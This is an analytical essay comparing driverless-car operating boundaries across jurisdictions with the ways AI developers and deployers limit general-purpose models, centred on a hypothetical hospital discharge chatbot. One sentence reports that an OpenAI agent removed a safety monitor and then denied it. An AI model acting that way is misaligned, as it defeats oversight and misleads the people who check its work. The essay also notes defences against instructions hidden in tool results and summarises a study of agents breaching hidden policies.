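San Diego's council heavily regulated the scooter companies Lime and Bird in 2022, and both eventually left, according to an ArcaMax survey of local economists on whether lawmakers should ban Waymo. People may see this as a warning about local control or as a success, depending on what they thought of the scooters. In the same survey, James Hamilton of the University of California, San Diego, opposed a ban and suggested that the state or city could instead make Waymo pay people $5,000 each in compensation.

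The campaign has combined problems that call for different powers. A city that wants to protect taxi drivers needs something close to a veto, because robotaxis take fares from those drivers no matter how safe they are. To keep cars off trolley tracks, it would only need a standing right to mark certain crossings where driverless cars may not stop. Waymo's argument against a patchwork of local rules is strong against the veto but weak against the marked crossings, because the company's maps already have to reflect thousands of local speed limits and turn bans. The transit agency would probably have a better chance with the narrower request, which would also solve the problem its own drivers face.

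In 2024, California legislators considered a bill, SB 915, that would have let each city that adopted a policy on driverless services consider maximum fares, a cap on the number of vehicles, data sharing, disabled access and annual inspections. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors supported it as a fix for a "flawed approach", but it did not become law. Capping the number of vehicles is a crude way to improve safety but a reasonable way to limit congestion, which the DMV's safety test does not cover.

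### Places that can already say no

One kind of local body in California, the airport, already has some discretion over commercial passenger services on its property, including driverless ones, according to a transport department report published by the City of Los Angeles (2025). Los Angeles's airport agency writes its own rules for ground transport, and companies typically have to apply for a licence agreement before operating there. San Diego's campaigners have also asked for a ban at San Diego International Airport. They would have to persuade the separate regional authority that runs the airport, which can withhold permission.

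An airport can do this partly because it is acting as a landlord. It has few roads and knows them well, and a refusal affects only trips to and from its terminals. None of this applies to a city's ordinary streets.

Any company that wants to test autonomous vehicles on New York City's streets needs approval from both the city and the state, according to a spokesperson for the city's transport department cited in *Are Tesla’s Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* (Khalifeh, 2026). Waymo obtained both permits in 2025, on the condition that a person sat behind the wheel at all times. Waymo said it drove thousands of autonomous miles, submitted 10 reports and met with the department more than 20 times.

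The city has something close to a veto over tests, because a test approved by the state could not go ahead without the city's approval. But this power covers only testing. The state has not allowed a commercial service with nobody at the wheel, and Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew her support for a bill that would have let Waymo start one outside New York City. The city's power also depends on how the law classifies a car. Tesla has been driving its Cybercabs around Manhattan and Brooklyn without a permit because the city counts them as supervised vehicles, and the transport department learned of them only when people noticed them on the road.

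New York's arrangement has produced a cautious test programme and a close relationship between one company and one city department, but no driverless taxi service. Whether that is a failure depends on how safe the service would have been, and nobody can judge that from the more than 20 meetings, because they were about cars with drivers.

### States that rule their cities out

Other states have used preemption, in which a higher government's rules displace those of a lower one. Under a 2022 state law, Pennsylvania's transport department regulates the safety and operation of driverless cars and issues permits for passenger service. A policy adviser in Philadelphia's transport office told council members in May 2026 that the city is "entirely preempted in regulating this technology", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The council could hold a hearing. Waymo sent it a statement promising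 to be a supportive neighbour, but declined to discuss when it would start.

Section 545.452 of the Texas Transportation Code, passed in 2017, bars cities and counties from imposing a franchise or any other regulation on the operation of automated vehicles. Austin therefore may not require a city permit, cap the fleet or bar only driverless cars from a district, but it may still enforce its ordinary traffic laws against a robotaxi.

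For years, Texas replaced the local rules it had displaced with few of its own. A company had to register and insure its vehicles, fit a recording device and ensure that the cars could obey traffic laws, but it did not need a state safety permit like California's. In 2025 the legislature voted to require commercial driverless operators to get authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend it if the vehicles endanger the public.

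The usual argument for preempting local rules is that one competent regulator is better than 50 amateur ones. This is often right, especially for judging software that is the same in every city. But a state can preempt local rules without appointing a competent regulator, which leaves little besides the developer's own judgment. Texas seems to have corrected this about eight years late. It still has no formal way for cities to share what they might know about their streets. A duty to notify or consult them would not have created a patchwork of local rules.

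### What the federal government decides

In the United States, the federal government regulates the vehicle, and the states regulate its use on the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, investigates defects and oversees recalls. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply, so the agency does not approve each model before it goes on sale. States license drivers, register vehicles, write traffic laws and issue permits such as California's.

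Federal preemption also separates how a vehicle performs from where it may drive. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, once a federal standard covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state or city may have its own standard for that aspect only if the two are identical. California could not set a stricter braking standard for robotaxis than the federal one, but it can ban them from freeways.

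Driverless cars make the division harder to apply because their software is both part of the vehicle and its driver. A rule that a car must recognise traffic cones could be a traffic law or a performance standard. As long as federal standards cover equipment and not driving behaviour, states can act without settling which it is. A federal standard for driving behaviour would make it necessary to settle this, because the standard might stop states from demanding more of the software on the same point. States would have a stronger claim to keep their power over where and when the cars drive, though a company might argue that closing freeways to a car that meets the federal standard for freeway driving amounts to demanding more of its software.

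Cars without manual controls already need approval from both levels of government. Federal standards were written for vehicles with a human driver, so a car with no steering wheel or brake pedal may not be able to meet them, but NHTSA can grant exemptions. Under such exemptions, it allowed Nuro in 2020 to build up to 5,000 small delivery vehicles over two years without features such as mirrors, and in August 2025 it let Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, demonstrate cars with no steering wheel or pedals.

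In California, a manufacturer needs such an exemption in some cases, but the exemption is never enough on its own. Under section 228.08(b)(3) of the state's rules, the manufacturer of a car without manual controls must show either that the car meets all federal standards or that it has an exemption. The California DMV then decides whether and where the car may drive. The state can also suspend a permit immediately if NHTSA finds that the driving system disables a safety feature required by federal law. This division seems sensible because federal engineers are well placed to judge whether a car needs a mirror if nobody will look in it, but they have no particular knowledge of driving conditions in Sacramento.

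In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred states and cities from regulating the design, construction or performance of highly automated vehicles, but the companion bill stalled in the Senate. Members of Congress have revived the idea several times since. California's freeway order of November 2026, which Kelety reported, suggests that states can still restrict how such cars are used.

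San Diego's council has endorsed a different kind of federal bill, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act (H.R. 10033). It would set national requirements for how driverless car companies coordinate with emergency services. National rules on this subject can fit with a campaign for local control, because fire crews everywhere need roughly the same things from a stalled robotaxi. If such a law set a national minimum, California's two-minute rule would stand, but a uniform national standard could displace it.

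### Approving the vehicle and the place separately

In California, one department approves the driving system and its operating area in a single permit. Germany, Great Britain and Japan separate the two decisions in different ways.

Germany's federal parliament amended the Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in defined operating areas. The manufacturer first needs an operating permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority, which checks whether the vehicle meets the technical requirements. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that will run the service, then proposes an area of public road. The authority responsible under state law must approve that area before the vehicle can drive itself there. A person called the technical supervisor must also be able to remotely shut the system down or clear it for a particular manoeuvre.

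Germany therefore separates two questions that an American ODD combines. The federal authority considers what the vehicle can do, and the state authority considers whether the particular streets suit it. A federal permit alone does not allow a vehicle to drive itself throughout Germany. Each state decides which body handles the second approval, and that body may not be municipal. This hardly matters in Hamburg and Berlin, which are both cities and states, but a town in Bavaria may not be the one that decides.

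Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets national government decide which vehicles to authorise as self-driving and gives local authorities a say over one use of them. The Transport Secretary authorises a vehicle if it can drive itself safely and legally in the locations and circumstances specified for it. The safety principles used to judge this must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

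A company that wants to carry passengers can also apply for an automated passenger service permit from the Transport Secretary in England or from ministers in Scotland or Wales. The permit specifies the area where the service may operate. If the service resembles a taxi or private hire service, the minister may grant the permit only with the consent of every licensing authority whose area it covers. In London that is Transport for London, and elsewhere it is usually the local council. Before granting any permit, the minister must also consult the traffic authorities and emergency services that the service is likely to affect substantially.

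This is close to what San Diego is asking for, and it answers the taxi committee's complaint about fairness, since the body that licenses ordinary taxis also has a say over driverless ones. It could also lead to the patchwork of local rules that the California Commission feared. England has well over 200 licensing authorities, and a robotaxi company in Greater Manchester would have to deal with ten. How much this matters will depend on whether councils use their consent to ask for useful local conditions or to protect the existing trade, and there is little experience so far to judge by. In June 2025 the government said it would bring the permit scheme forward so that small pilots could start in spring 2026, and would bring in the rest of the Act in the second half of 2027.

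In Japan, the national transport ministry approves the driving system and sets the conditions for its use, such as a maximum speed or a type of route. Since April 2023, an amendment to the Road Traffic Act has also required operators of vehicles with no driver to get a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, the civilian body that oversees the local police. The operator submits a plan with the route and times, which must fit the ministry's conditions.

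The commission must hear the mayor of each municipality on the route before it grants a permit. The mayor's opinion is not binding, but it bears on whether the service meets a requirement that it carry people or goods in a way that improves convenience or welfare for local residents. California has no such requirement. A mayor can therefore argue that nobody needs the service, and the commission has legal grounds to consider that argument, which was out of order in San Diego.

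The first permit went to Eiheiji, a town in Fukui Prefecture, where slow electric carts run along a former railway line. The Japanese procedure suits a project like that, with one route and one mayor who probably wants it. It would be much slower for a company with Waymo's ambitions, which might have to wait while a commission heard dozens of mayors. Hearing them would still be less of a burden than needing their consent, and it would give a Californian city considerably more influence than sending a letter does.

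The table shows who holds each power in these places. "Narrow" means to tighten the boundary of a service that already has permission, and "veto" means to stop a service from starting.

| Place | Who declares the boundary | Who approves it | Who may narrow it | Who may veto it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | The developer, in its ODD | The DMV for driving; the Public Utilities Commission for paid rides | The developer; the DMV; emergency officials, for a limited time | Either state agency, on its own legal grounds; airports, on their own property |
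| New York City (testing only) | The company, in its applications | The state and the city | The state or the city, through its permit | The state or the city |
| Texas | The company | The state Department of Motor Vehicles, which authorises the operator | The company; the same department | The same department; no city |
| Germany | The manufacturer for the vehicle; its keeper for the operating area | The Federal Motor Transport Authority for the vehicle; the authority named by state law for the area | Either authority, within its own approval | Either authority |
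| Great Britain (taxi-like services) | The developer for the vehicle; the service operator for the area | The Transport Secretary for the vehicle; the Transport Secretary or Scottish or Welsh ministers for the service | The ministers, through the authorisation or permit | The ministers; each local licensing authority, for its own area |
| Japan | The operator, in a plan that fits the ministry's conditions | The transport ministry for the driving system; the prefecture's public safety commission for the service | The ministry or the commission | The ministry or the commission; mayors are heard but have no veto |

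## How developers and deployers set the permitted uses of a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model usually reaches the public without any agency approving its permitted uses. Statutes forbid some uses, but developers and deployers set most of the limits in four kinds of documents that they write themselves.

| Layer | Who writes it | Who can change it | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
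| Behaviour document: how the model should respond | The developer | The developer | The developer treats the lapse as a fault and may retrain the model |
| Usage policy: what customers may do with the model | The developer | The developer | The developer may warn, suspend or cut off the customer |
| System prompt and tool permissions: what the model should do in one product | The deployer, or its software supplier | The same | The deployer rewrites the prompt or disconnects the tool |
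| Licence: what people may do with a downloaded model | The developer | The developer, mainly for later releases | The developer may end the licence or sue, but cannot switch off the copy |

The first three layers would apply to the hospital chatbot from the first section, which explains discharge instructions to patients, if the hospital used a model over the internet. If the hospital downloaded a model, the licence would largely replace the usage policy.

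The companies' terms for the deployer, which in this case is the hospital, can be confusing. OpenAI calls the organisations that build on its models "developers", and Anthropic calls them "operators".

### Behaviour documents

A behaviour document sets out how a developer's model should behave, and the developer trains and tests the model against it. OpenAI published the first version of its behaviour document, the Model Spec, in 2024 and last revised it on 29 October 2026. The revision groups the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI did this because models need good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

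The part that matters most for operating boundaries is the chain of command, which ranks instructions by where they come from. OpenAI (2025) set out five levels in the Spec of October 2025:

- Root: rules in the Spec itself that nobody can override, including OpenAI in its messages to the model.
- System: rules that OpenAI can vary, for instance by product or by the user's age.
- Developer: the deployer's instructions, plus some defaults that the deployer can replace.
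- User: the requests of the person in the conversation, plus defaults that an explicit instruction can change.
- Guideline: weak defaults, such as tone, that can give way to context alone.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the latest version of the Model Spec with the previous one and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, deployers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

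Only a small part of OpenAI's Model Spec is fixed. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the top two levels as hard rules, mostly prohibitions aimed at catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and lawbreaking, and everything below them as defaults. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new version of the spec keeps that balance, with firm limits only where people need protecting.

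The limit that a hospital would care about most, the one on medical advice, was a default in OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec. The Spec told the model to provide information without giving regulated advice, so a patient who felt dizzy would hear about possible causes but not receive a diagnosis. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists this rule at the deployer's level, which means that, under the Spec, a hospital could instruct the model to go further.

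OpenAI argues that deployers should have "broad latitude" because those who restrict their users too much will lose business to competitors. That may hold for a writing assistant, but the argument is much weaker for a patient being discharged from hospital, who gets whichever chatbot the hospital bought. Competition also doesn't correct deployers who restrict their users too little, since users may well prefer a chatbot that answers too freely.

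Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, which relies more on character and judgment than on rules. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's October rewrite, if anything, widened this contrast. Anthropic describes three "principals" whose wishes Claude has to weigh: Anthropic, the deployers and the users. Anthropic may also give Claude supplementary guidelines on particular subjects, such as medical advice. Claude should put these guidelines ahead of general helpfulness, though they should never conflict with the constitution.

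The constitution also sets a few protections for users that the deployer cannot override. Whatever the hospital's instructions, Claude should tell a patient when it cannot help, so that the patient can ask elsewhere, and should point to emergency services or give basic safety information if a life is at risk. It is sensible for the developer to set these protections centrally, because a hospital that told its chatbot to discuss only the discharge leaflet might not have considered a patient who reports chest pain.

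Yuval Shany, a professor of international law at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, rated Claude's constitution fairly well for openness. Many parts are broad principles rather than clear-cut rules, but in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany credits it with concrete examples, ranked priorities and hard constraints. He also notes that it openly gives Anthropic's interests general precedence over those of deployers and users.

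OpenAI and Anthropic can each change its own document without anyone else's consent. At OpenAI, any employee can propose an edit, and a group from several departments approves the final text. The company also takes public feedback, which it says has led to many changes. Anthropic says in its constitution that the document is likely to change in important ways, but Mowshowitz notes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it does not address who has to approve the changes. He thinks it is far too early to make the constitution hard to amend, and he is probably right, but it could name the people who may amend it without becoming hard to amend.

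When a model departs from its behaviour document, no customer has broken a rule. OpenAI says it treats training that teaches the wrong behaviour as a serious bug, and it admits that its models do not fully match its Model Spec. In OpenAI's test scenarios, GPT-4o complied with the Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Newer models have since replaced all three. The scores average over everything in the Spec, including personality and tone. A hospital therefore can't treat 87% as the chance that an answer about tablets is acceptable, but it can conclude that a rule in the Spec falls some way short of a guarantee.

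People who write behaviour documents for AI models have had very little guidance like the SAE definitions and ISO attribute lists available to car developers. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) found hardly any independent guidance, so they propose a taxonomy and drafting advice in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*. They also list eight problems that remain open.

### Usage policies

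A usage policy applies to the people who use a model and forms part of the customer's contract with the developer. If a hospital breaks the policy, the developer can close its account, even if the model behaved as the developer intended.

The two layers can also change independently. OpenAI's March 2023 policy forbade customers to use its models to tell people whether they had a health condition or how to treat one. From January 2024, customers could provide tailored medical advice if a qualified professional reviewed it and they disclosed the use of AI. The October 2025 version requires "appropriate involvement" by a licensed professional, which is looser than review. People on social media took this version to mean that ChatGPT would stop discussing health. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, replied that the model's behaviour had not changed. The policy limited what customers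 could build, while ChatGPT went on answering health questions from the public.

Other developers have set quite different limits. The table gives their published terms as of 2025. Companies often revise these terms, and a large hospital may negotiate its own contract.

| Developer | What the terms ban | Who must review outputs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (October 2025) | Tailored advice that requires a licence, including medical advice, with no licensed professional appropriately involved; automated high-stakes medical decisions with no human review | A licensed professional must be involved, in a way the policy leaves open; a human must review high-stakes decisions |
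| Anthropic (September 2025) | Medical guidance to the public that does not meet its conditions for high-risk uses, one of which is telling people that AI helped to produce it | A qualified professional must review the content before it reaches the person |
| Google Cloud (2025) | Clinical purposes; use as a substitute for professional medical advice; any use that needs a regulator's clearance. Scheduling and other administrative work is allowed | Nobody, because review does not lift the ban |

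Anthropic's terms cover patient care as well as diagnosis, so a nurse would apparently have to read each of the discharge chatbot's answers before the patient saw it. A patient who asked about a dressing at two in the morning would have to wait for the day shift. The hospital might argue that its clinicians had already reviewed the leaflet and that the chatbot was only rewording it. That argument would not apply to questions the leaflet does not quite cover, which are presumably the ones patients would ask.

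OpenAI's wording is easier to satisfy, because the clinicians who wrote the leaflet and approved the project could well count as appropriately involved. Google's terms come close to ruling the chatbot out, since helping a patient take the right tablets is hard to describe as an administrative task.

So the same plan for a ward could be permitted, permitted with a condition that defeats its purpose, or forbidden, depending on the supplier. The three companies' models are unlikely to differ nearly that much in safety. The terms reflect how much legal risk each company will accept and how much it wants hospital customers, at least as much as they reflect any measurement of what its model can do. SAE acknowledges that business considerations also shape the ODDs of cars, but a car developer also has to persuade a state that the result is safe.

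### System prompts and tool permissions

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the deployer gives the model for the whole of a conversation, normally out of the user's sight. The hospital might use one to tell the chatbot to answer only from the patient's own discharge letter, write in plain English, give the ward's telephone number for any question about a wound, and never suggest changing a dose.

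The hospital also decides which tools to connect, meaning programs the model can call, such as a search engine or an appointment system. In OpenAI's scheme, a system or deployer message lists the available tools, and text returned by a tool has no authority of its own. If someone had hidden an instruction in a scanned letter, the model should treat it as information and not follow it.

Tool permissions set a firmer boundary than prompts because they don't depend on the model following instructions. A model told not to cancel appointments might still cancel them, but it can't if its account can only view them. Such an account is the chatbot's closest equivalent to a geofence. Similarly, a model with no connection to the prescribing system can't issue a prescription, however hard a user tries to persuade it. Developers were recently reminded of this difference when, as Constantin recounts,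 OpenAI disclosed a week before the new Spec came out that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

In the October revision, OpenAI moved its rule on controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level, which turned a fixed rule into a default. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although the answer he got from an AI model was that it made no practical difference. If the hospital wants the chatbot to check with the patient before every booking, it should write that into its prompt or, better, build the confirmation into the booking software. But OpenAI also added a root-level rule that requires the model to treat its side effects "as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even where the task looks like a test. The new text also prohibits the model from getting round a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly.

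A software supplier often sits between the developer and the hospital. The supplier may write the system prompt, and the hospital may never see it. OpenAI can also insert system messages, and its 2025 Spec warned that deployers may not know what these contain or even that they exist. The public version of the Spec may also leave out details. A hospital may be unable to obtain all the instructions that govern a chatbot used in its name, even though a member of the public in San José can look up Waymo's approved ODD.

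The model also has little information about the hospital. OpenAI explains that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the interaction, which rarely includes the user's full situation or the safeguards that exist outside the conversation. The hospital's model cannot detect that the discharge nurse has gone home unless someone has arranged for it to receive that information.

### Licences for downloadable models

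Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which lets anyone with suitable computers run the model. A hospital might do this so that patients' letters never leave the building. The developer then can't see the conversations and has no account to suspend, so any remaining limits are in the licence.

Licences vary widely in the uses they forbid. The licence that the BigScience research project attached to its BLOOM model in 2022 forbids using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results, and anyone who passes on a modified version must include the same ban. Meta's licences for its Llama models include an acceptable use policy that forbids the unlicensed practice of medicine, which would more likely apply to someone posing as a doctor than to a hospital. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the licence, and the user must then delete the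 model. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lists no forbidden uses, along with a short policy in which it asks users to obey the law. OpenAI therefore had a rule on medical advice for customers of its hosted models but not for people who downloaded gpt-oss.

*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, charities and universities, suggests a licence that prohibits harmful applications, at least for specialised open models. It recommends this in addition to its baseline practice of building in safety features that users can't easily remove. It also warns that once the weights are released, the developer effectively can't decommission systems that others have built with them.

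A hospital has the most freedom to loosen limits when it downloads a model, since its engineers could retrain the model until it stopped refusing requests. The hospital can also keep a downloaded model unchanged, which hosted services often don't allow. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that OpenAI began introducing GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on 9 July 2026 and plans to retire it from ordinary chat there on 23 December. A hospital that spent the autumn testing how that model explained blood thinners would have to start again with its successor, even if neither the hospital's rules nor the developer's policy had changed.

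### What the hospital can change, and what nobody has written down

If the hospital uses the hosted version of the chatbot, the developer sets the outer limits. The hospital can't authorise help with a weapon, and under Anthropic's 2025 terms it can't drop the professional's review. But it can make almost any limit stricter, for example by confining the chatbot to one leaflet, forbidding all talk of doses, or allowing only patients on a single ward to use it.

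A deployer can also loosen many of the model's restrictions. It can switch off defaults about tone and format, tell the model that its users are pharmacists who need exact figures, or, under the Spec of February 2025, lift the default against regulated advice. The usage policy would still apply to regulated advice, so a hospital could do something that one of the developer's documents permits and another prohibits, and its manager would have to read both to find out.

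Patients can also adjust some of the model's behavior. A patient who asks for shorter answers should get them, unless the hospital has said otherwise. If a patient says they plan to stop taking a blood thinner, the new Spec would have GPT bring up the consequences and help the patient reflect. GPT should not act on its own prediction of what the patient will eventually want, because OpenAI thinks this would undermine human agency by "substituting its own judgment". The Spec leaves the model to work out how this fits with an instruction never to discuss doses.

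Several conditions that a nurse would ask about first appear in none of the developer's layers:

- Patient group. OpenAI's Spec has extra safeguards for users under 18, but the developers' rules do not distinguish an adult with a sprained wrist from one who has dementia, failing kidneys or a head still foggy from anaesthetic.
- Language. The policies do not say in which languages a model is fit to explain medicines.
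- Staffing. Anthropic's terms call for a qualified professional but not for any number of them, or for an answer within any particular time.
- Time of day. The terms are the same at noon as at 3 a.m., when a wrong answer is less likely to meet anyone who could correct it.

A careful hospital would write all of these into its own rules, but nothing in the developer's layers requires it to, and it may have no test results on which to base the limits. By contrast, the sample ODD for downtown Detroit specified even lane width and the sun's height.

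Intended-use statements for AI models go back mainly to model cards, short documents that Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A card names the model's primary uses and users and the uses that are out of scope. It also lists factors that might affect performance, such as groups of people, the instruments that produce the input and the surrounding environment, and gives test results broken down by those factors. One of the paper's example cards, for a detector of smiles in photographs, warned against using the detector to judge people's emotions.

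That format suited models with one job. The card for Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, gives the intended use of its conversational versions as assistant-like chat, which excludes very little. Its one real condition is language. The card lists eight supported languages, including Portuguese, and use in any other is out of scope unless a deployer does further work. The Partnership on AI still recommends that developers give deployers documentation of suggested uses and limitations, but this documentation mostly no longer links each permitted use to a test under the conditions of that use.

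### Beside the approval of a car's boundary

In California, Waymo needs new approval to drive on a new type of road, and must include an updated safety case in its amended application. OpenAI, by contrast, revised its Spec in August and again in October 2026 without needing outside approval. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a welcome new section in the August version, "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Between 2023 and 2025, the company's rule on medical advice changed from a ban to permission with review, and then to permission with involvement. The models improved a great deal in that time, so the old ban may have become too strict. But no developer had to show an outsider that its models' capabilities had changed before it changed their permitted uses.

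The boundaries also differ in form. An ODD lists conditions, and California expects the company to have tested across them. Usage policies mostly list forbidden uses, and any other use is allowed, whether or not it has been tested. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI gave deployers access to healthcare configurations of its models, which can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite what they find. The release note says they "do not replace professional medical judgment". From that statement, a hospital can tell who remains responsible, but not which patients or questions the configurations are suitable for.

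An operational design domain (ODD) as broad as Waymo's also amounts to a short list of exclusions, so cars compare less favorably with general-purpose models than it might seem. But California had an official who could close the freeways to Waymo when the exclusions turned out to be too few.

### Whether uses can be listed in advance

Developers have good reason to specify what is prohibited rather than what is permitted, because nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model in advance. OpenAI compares its Model Spec to a written constitution, which can't foresee every case and needs interpretation and rulings to fill the gaps. It adds that training can't cover every behaviour either, because many rare situations appear only at scale. If a developer had to approve each use before anyone tried it, most of the harmless and useful ones would never happen. People shouldn't need prior approval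 for harmless uses such as drafting a wedding speech.

OpenAI defends explicit rules despite this, saying that intelligence alone can't settle which trade-offs to make and that such rules give people something to dispute. But it is hard to write rules that help with borderline cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about hard cases. A boundary defined as "medical advice" has the same weakness, since everyone agrees about the extremes and the discharge chatbot falls in between.

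The argument that nobody can list all of a general-purpose model's uses in advance explains why the developer's general policy is vague, but not why no later document has to be precise. Car companies can't list every scene a car will meet either, so an operational design domain (ODD) describes conditions instead. Nobody could have listed the discharge chatbot when the model was trained, but its use is well known by the time the hospital signs a contract. The parties can then state which patients it will serve, in which languages and with which staff on call, even though the same model can also write poetry.

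A developer with a vast number of customers can't study every ward, and a hospital would not welcome a six-month review. But OpenAI screens customers when it thinks the stakes are high enough. Its GPT-6 Rosalind Research model, for work in the life sciences, is open only to organisations and individual users that OpenAI has approved, and in company workspaces it is off until an administrator turns it on. That screening concerns who the users are more than the conditions they work in, and it is meant to prevent misuse of biology rather than honest mistakes about medication. For patient-facing chatbots, a developer might use a lighter version, asking the hospital for a single page describing its patients, languages, hours and reviewing staff, and for the results of a trial in those conditions.

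## Whether a general-purpose model can have an operational design domain

A hospital that wrote down its chatbot's patients, languages, hours and reviewing staff would have something close to an operational design domain (ODD). In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf (2023) argued that all AI systems need an ODD, including general-purpose models. The security company Trail of Bits published the paper, which reached the preprint server arXiv in June 2026.

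### Khlaaf's argument

In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and its risk depends on how severe and how likely the harm is. Both depend on the circumstances. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in a storm, so an assessor can't judge how risky the car is without knowing the conditions it will drive in.

The next premise is that general-purpose models have no stated operating circumstances. Most audits examine a model's general properties, and Khlaaf says that the number of possible applications makes assessing a model's overall risk "intractable". Each intended use therefore needs its own ODD and risk assessment. The same hazard may have different causes and consequences in different uses. For example, confusing two numbers does far more damage in a medication list than in a poem.

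Khlaaf also rejects the idea that a system is safe if it does what its designers intended, because a system can meet its specification and still hurt someone. By this reasoning, OpenAI's Model Spec is a list of requirements, and a model that followed all of it would still need a risk assessment for the ward.

She draws an analogy with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle for every domain. AI assessors can therefore evaluate a model for one task without first working out how to evaluate it for all conceivable tasks.

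The analogy is good, but it leaves more room for testing the model itself than Khlaaf suggests. Aviation regulators also certify engines separately from aircraft. An engine's certificate saves each aircraft builder from evaluating the engine from scratch, though the builder must still show that the whole aircraft is safe before it is approved to fly. A developer's tests of a model could serve the same purpose.

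The first premise is also weaker for deliberate misuse than for accidents. Someone who wants help with a weapon will ignore the stated conditions, so the developer has to assess the model under any conditions that person might choose. The hospital is mostly worried about honest patients getting wrong answers, and the premise seems right for that case.

### The hospital chatbot in five categories

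Khlaaf divides an AI system's ODD into five categories. The table fills them in for the chatbot that explains discharge instructions.

| Category | What it covers | Possible entry for the discharge chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field and task | Human health: explaining a discharge letter that a clinician has approved |
| Users | Everyone with a part in the system, including the people whose data it uses and anyone who checks it | Adults leaving one surgical ward; relatives who help them; the nurse who takes over difficult conversations |
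| Vector | The routes by which a fault or an attack can enter and spread | Scanned letters; the chat window; a link to the appointment system |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, pregnancy, health status and others | English and Portuguese only; no patients with dementia; no pregnant patients |
| Assets | Data, equipment, staff and money that could suffer | Patient records; the ward's telephone line; nurses' time |

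Assessors then consider the categories in combination and record each hazard they find. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier that is more likely to miss tumours on darker skin because its training data under-represented it. A comparable hazard for the hospital might involve a Portuguese-speaking patient whose letter is in English. The chatbot translates "every other day" as "every day", so the patient takes twice the intended dose of a blood thinner and could have a fatal bleed. A pharmacist could reduce the risk by checking a fixed translation of each dosing line. The assessors would then rate the hazard again and continue until the remaining risk was acceptable.

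They would have trouble with the rating, because Khlaaf's paper doesn't cover how to estimate likelihood. A hospital could use the method to identify that a mistranslated dose could kill someone, but not to estimate whether to expect one such error in a thousand conversations or one in a million. It would need to run a trial on the ward to find that rate.

Khlaaf's categories also differ from ISO's attributes for cars, which are conditions that can have limits, such as rainfall or speed. Her categories are mainly places to look for hazards, and "assets" is a list of things that might be damaged. They don't include time of day or the number of nurses on duty, although she encourages deployers to add categories.

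She is more precise about human review than the developers' usage policies are. Her taxonomy has nine roles for a human in the loop, including correcting the output, slowing the process down and being accountable for the result. If a policy calls for a professional's "appropriate involvement", the hospital has to guess which of these roles the professional should fill.

### Sensing a road and sensing a conversation

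A written condition is of limited use if nothing can detect when it stops holding. A car can compare its position with a map, and its cameras can register fog. But a chatbot mostly receives text, which may not reveal whether the user is the patient, the patient's daughter or someone else. The same question about the largest safe dose of a painkiller could come from a careful parent or from someone in danger. People may also misstate who they are.

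*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) shows how much this can matter in an ordinary office. In one case, a user asks an AI assistant to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains a file called "Team Reference Sheet", which holds pay guidance that only managers and the personnel department may see. The assistant shares the file because neither its name nor anything else the assistant receives reveals the restriction.

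The researchers built 60 such cases and 60 harmless ones and ran five models on them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model broke the hidden rule in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. The researchers had deliberately removed the facts needed for a correct decision, so these failures are not evidence of poor reasoning. A separate checking program given a database of those facts judged 93.0% of the actions correctly, compared with 68.8% for a checker that used only content.

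*AgentBoundary* (2026) uses a related design, pairing cases that have the same tools and workflow but differ in the surrounding facts that make an action authorised or forbidden. A boundary that names only the action would be wrong for one case in each pair.

The remedy is to give the AI system the relevant facts. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026) proposes a "domain interface" that would supply a field's rules and conditions in a form the system can use. A hospital already stores many of these facts, such as whether a patient has failing kidneys or whether a nurse is on duty, but no hospital database records who is holding the phone.

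General-purpose models differ from cars in degree. Waymo's cars drove into freeway closures even though their cameras were pointed at them, because a car can sense something without interpreting it correctly. A developer can still collect thousands of pictures of traffic cones and train a car to recognise them better, but better training cannot recover a fact that never reached the model.

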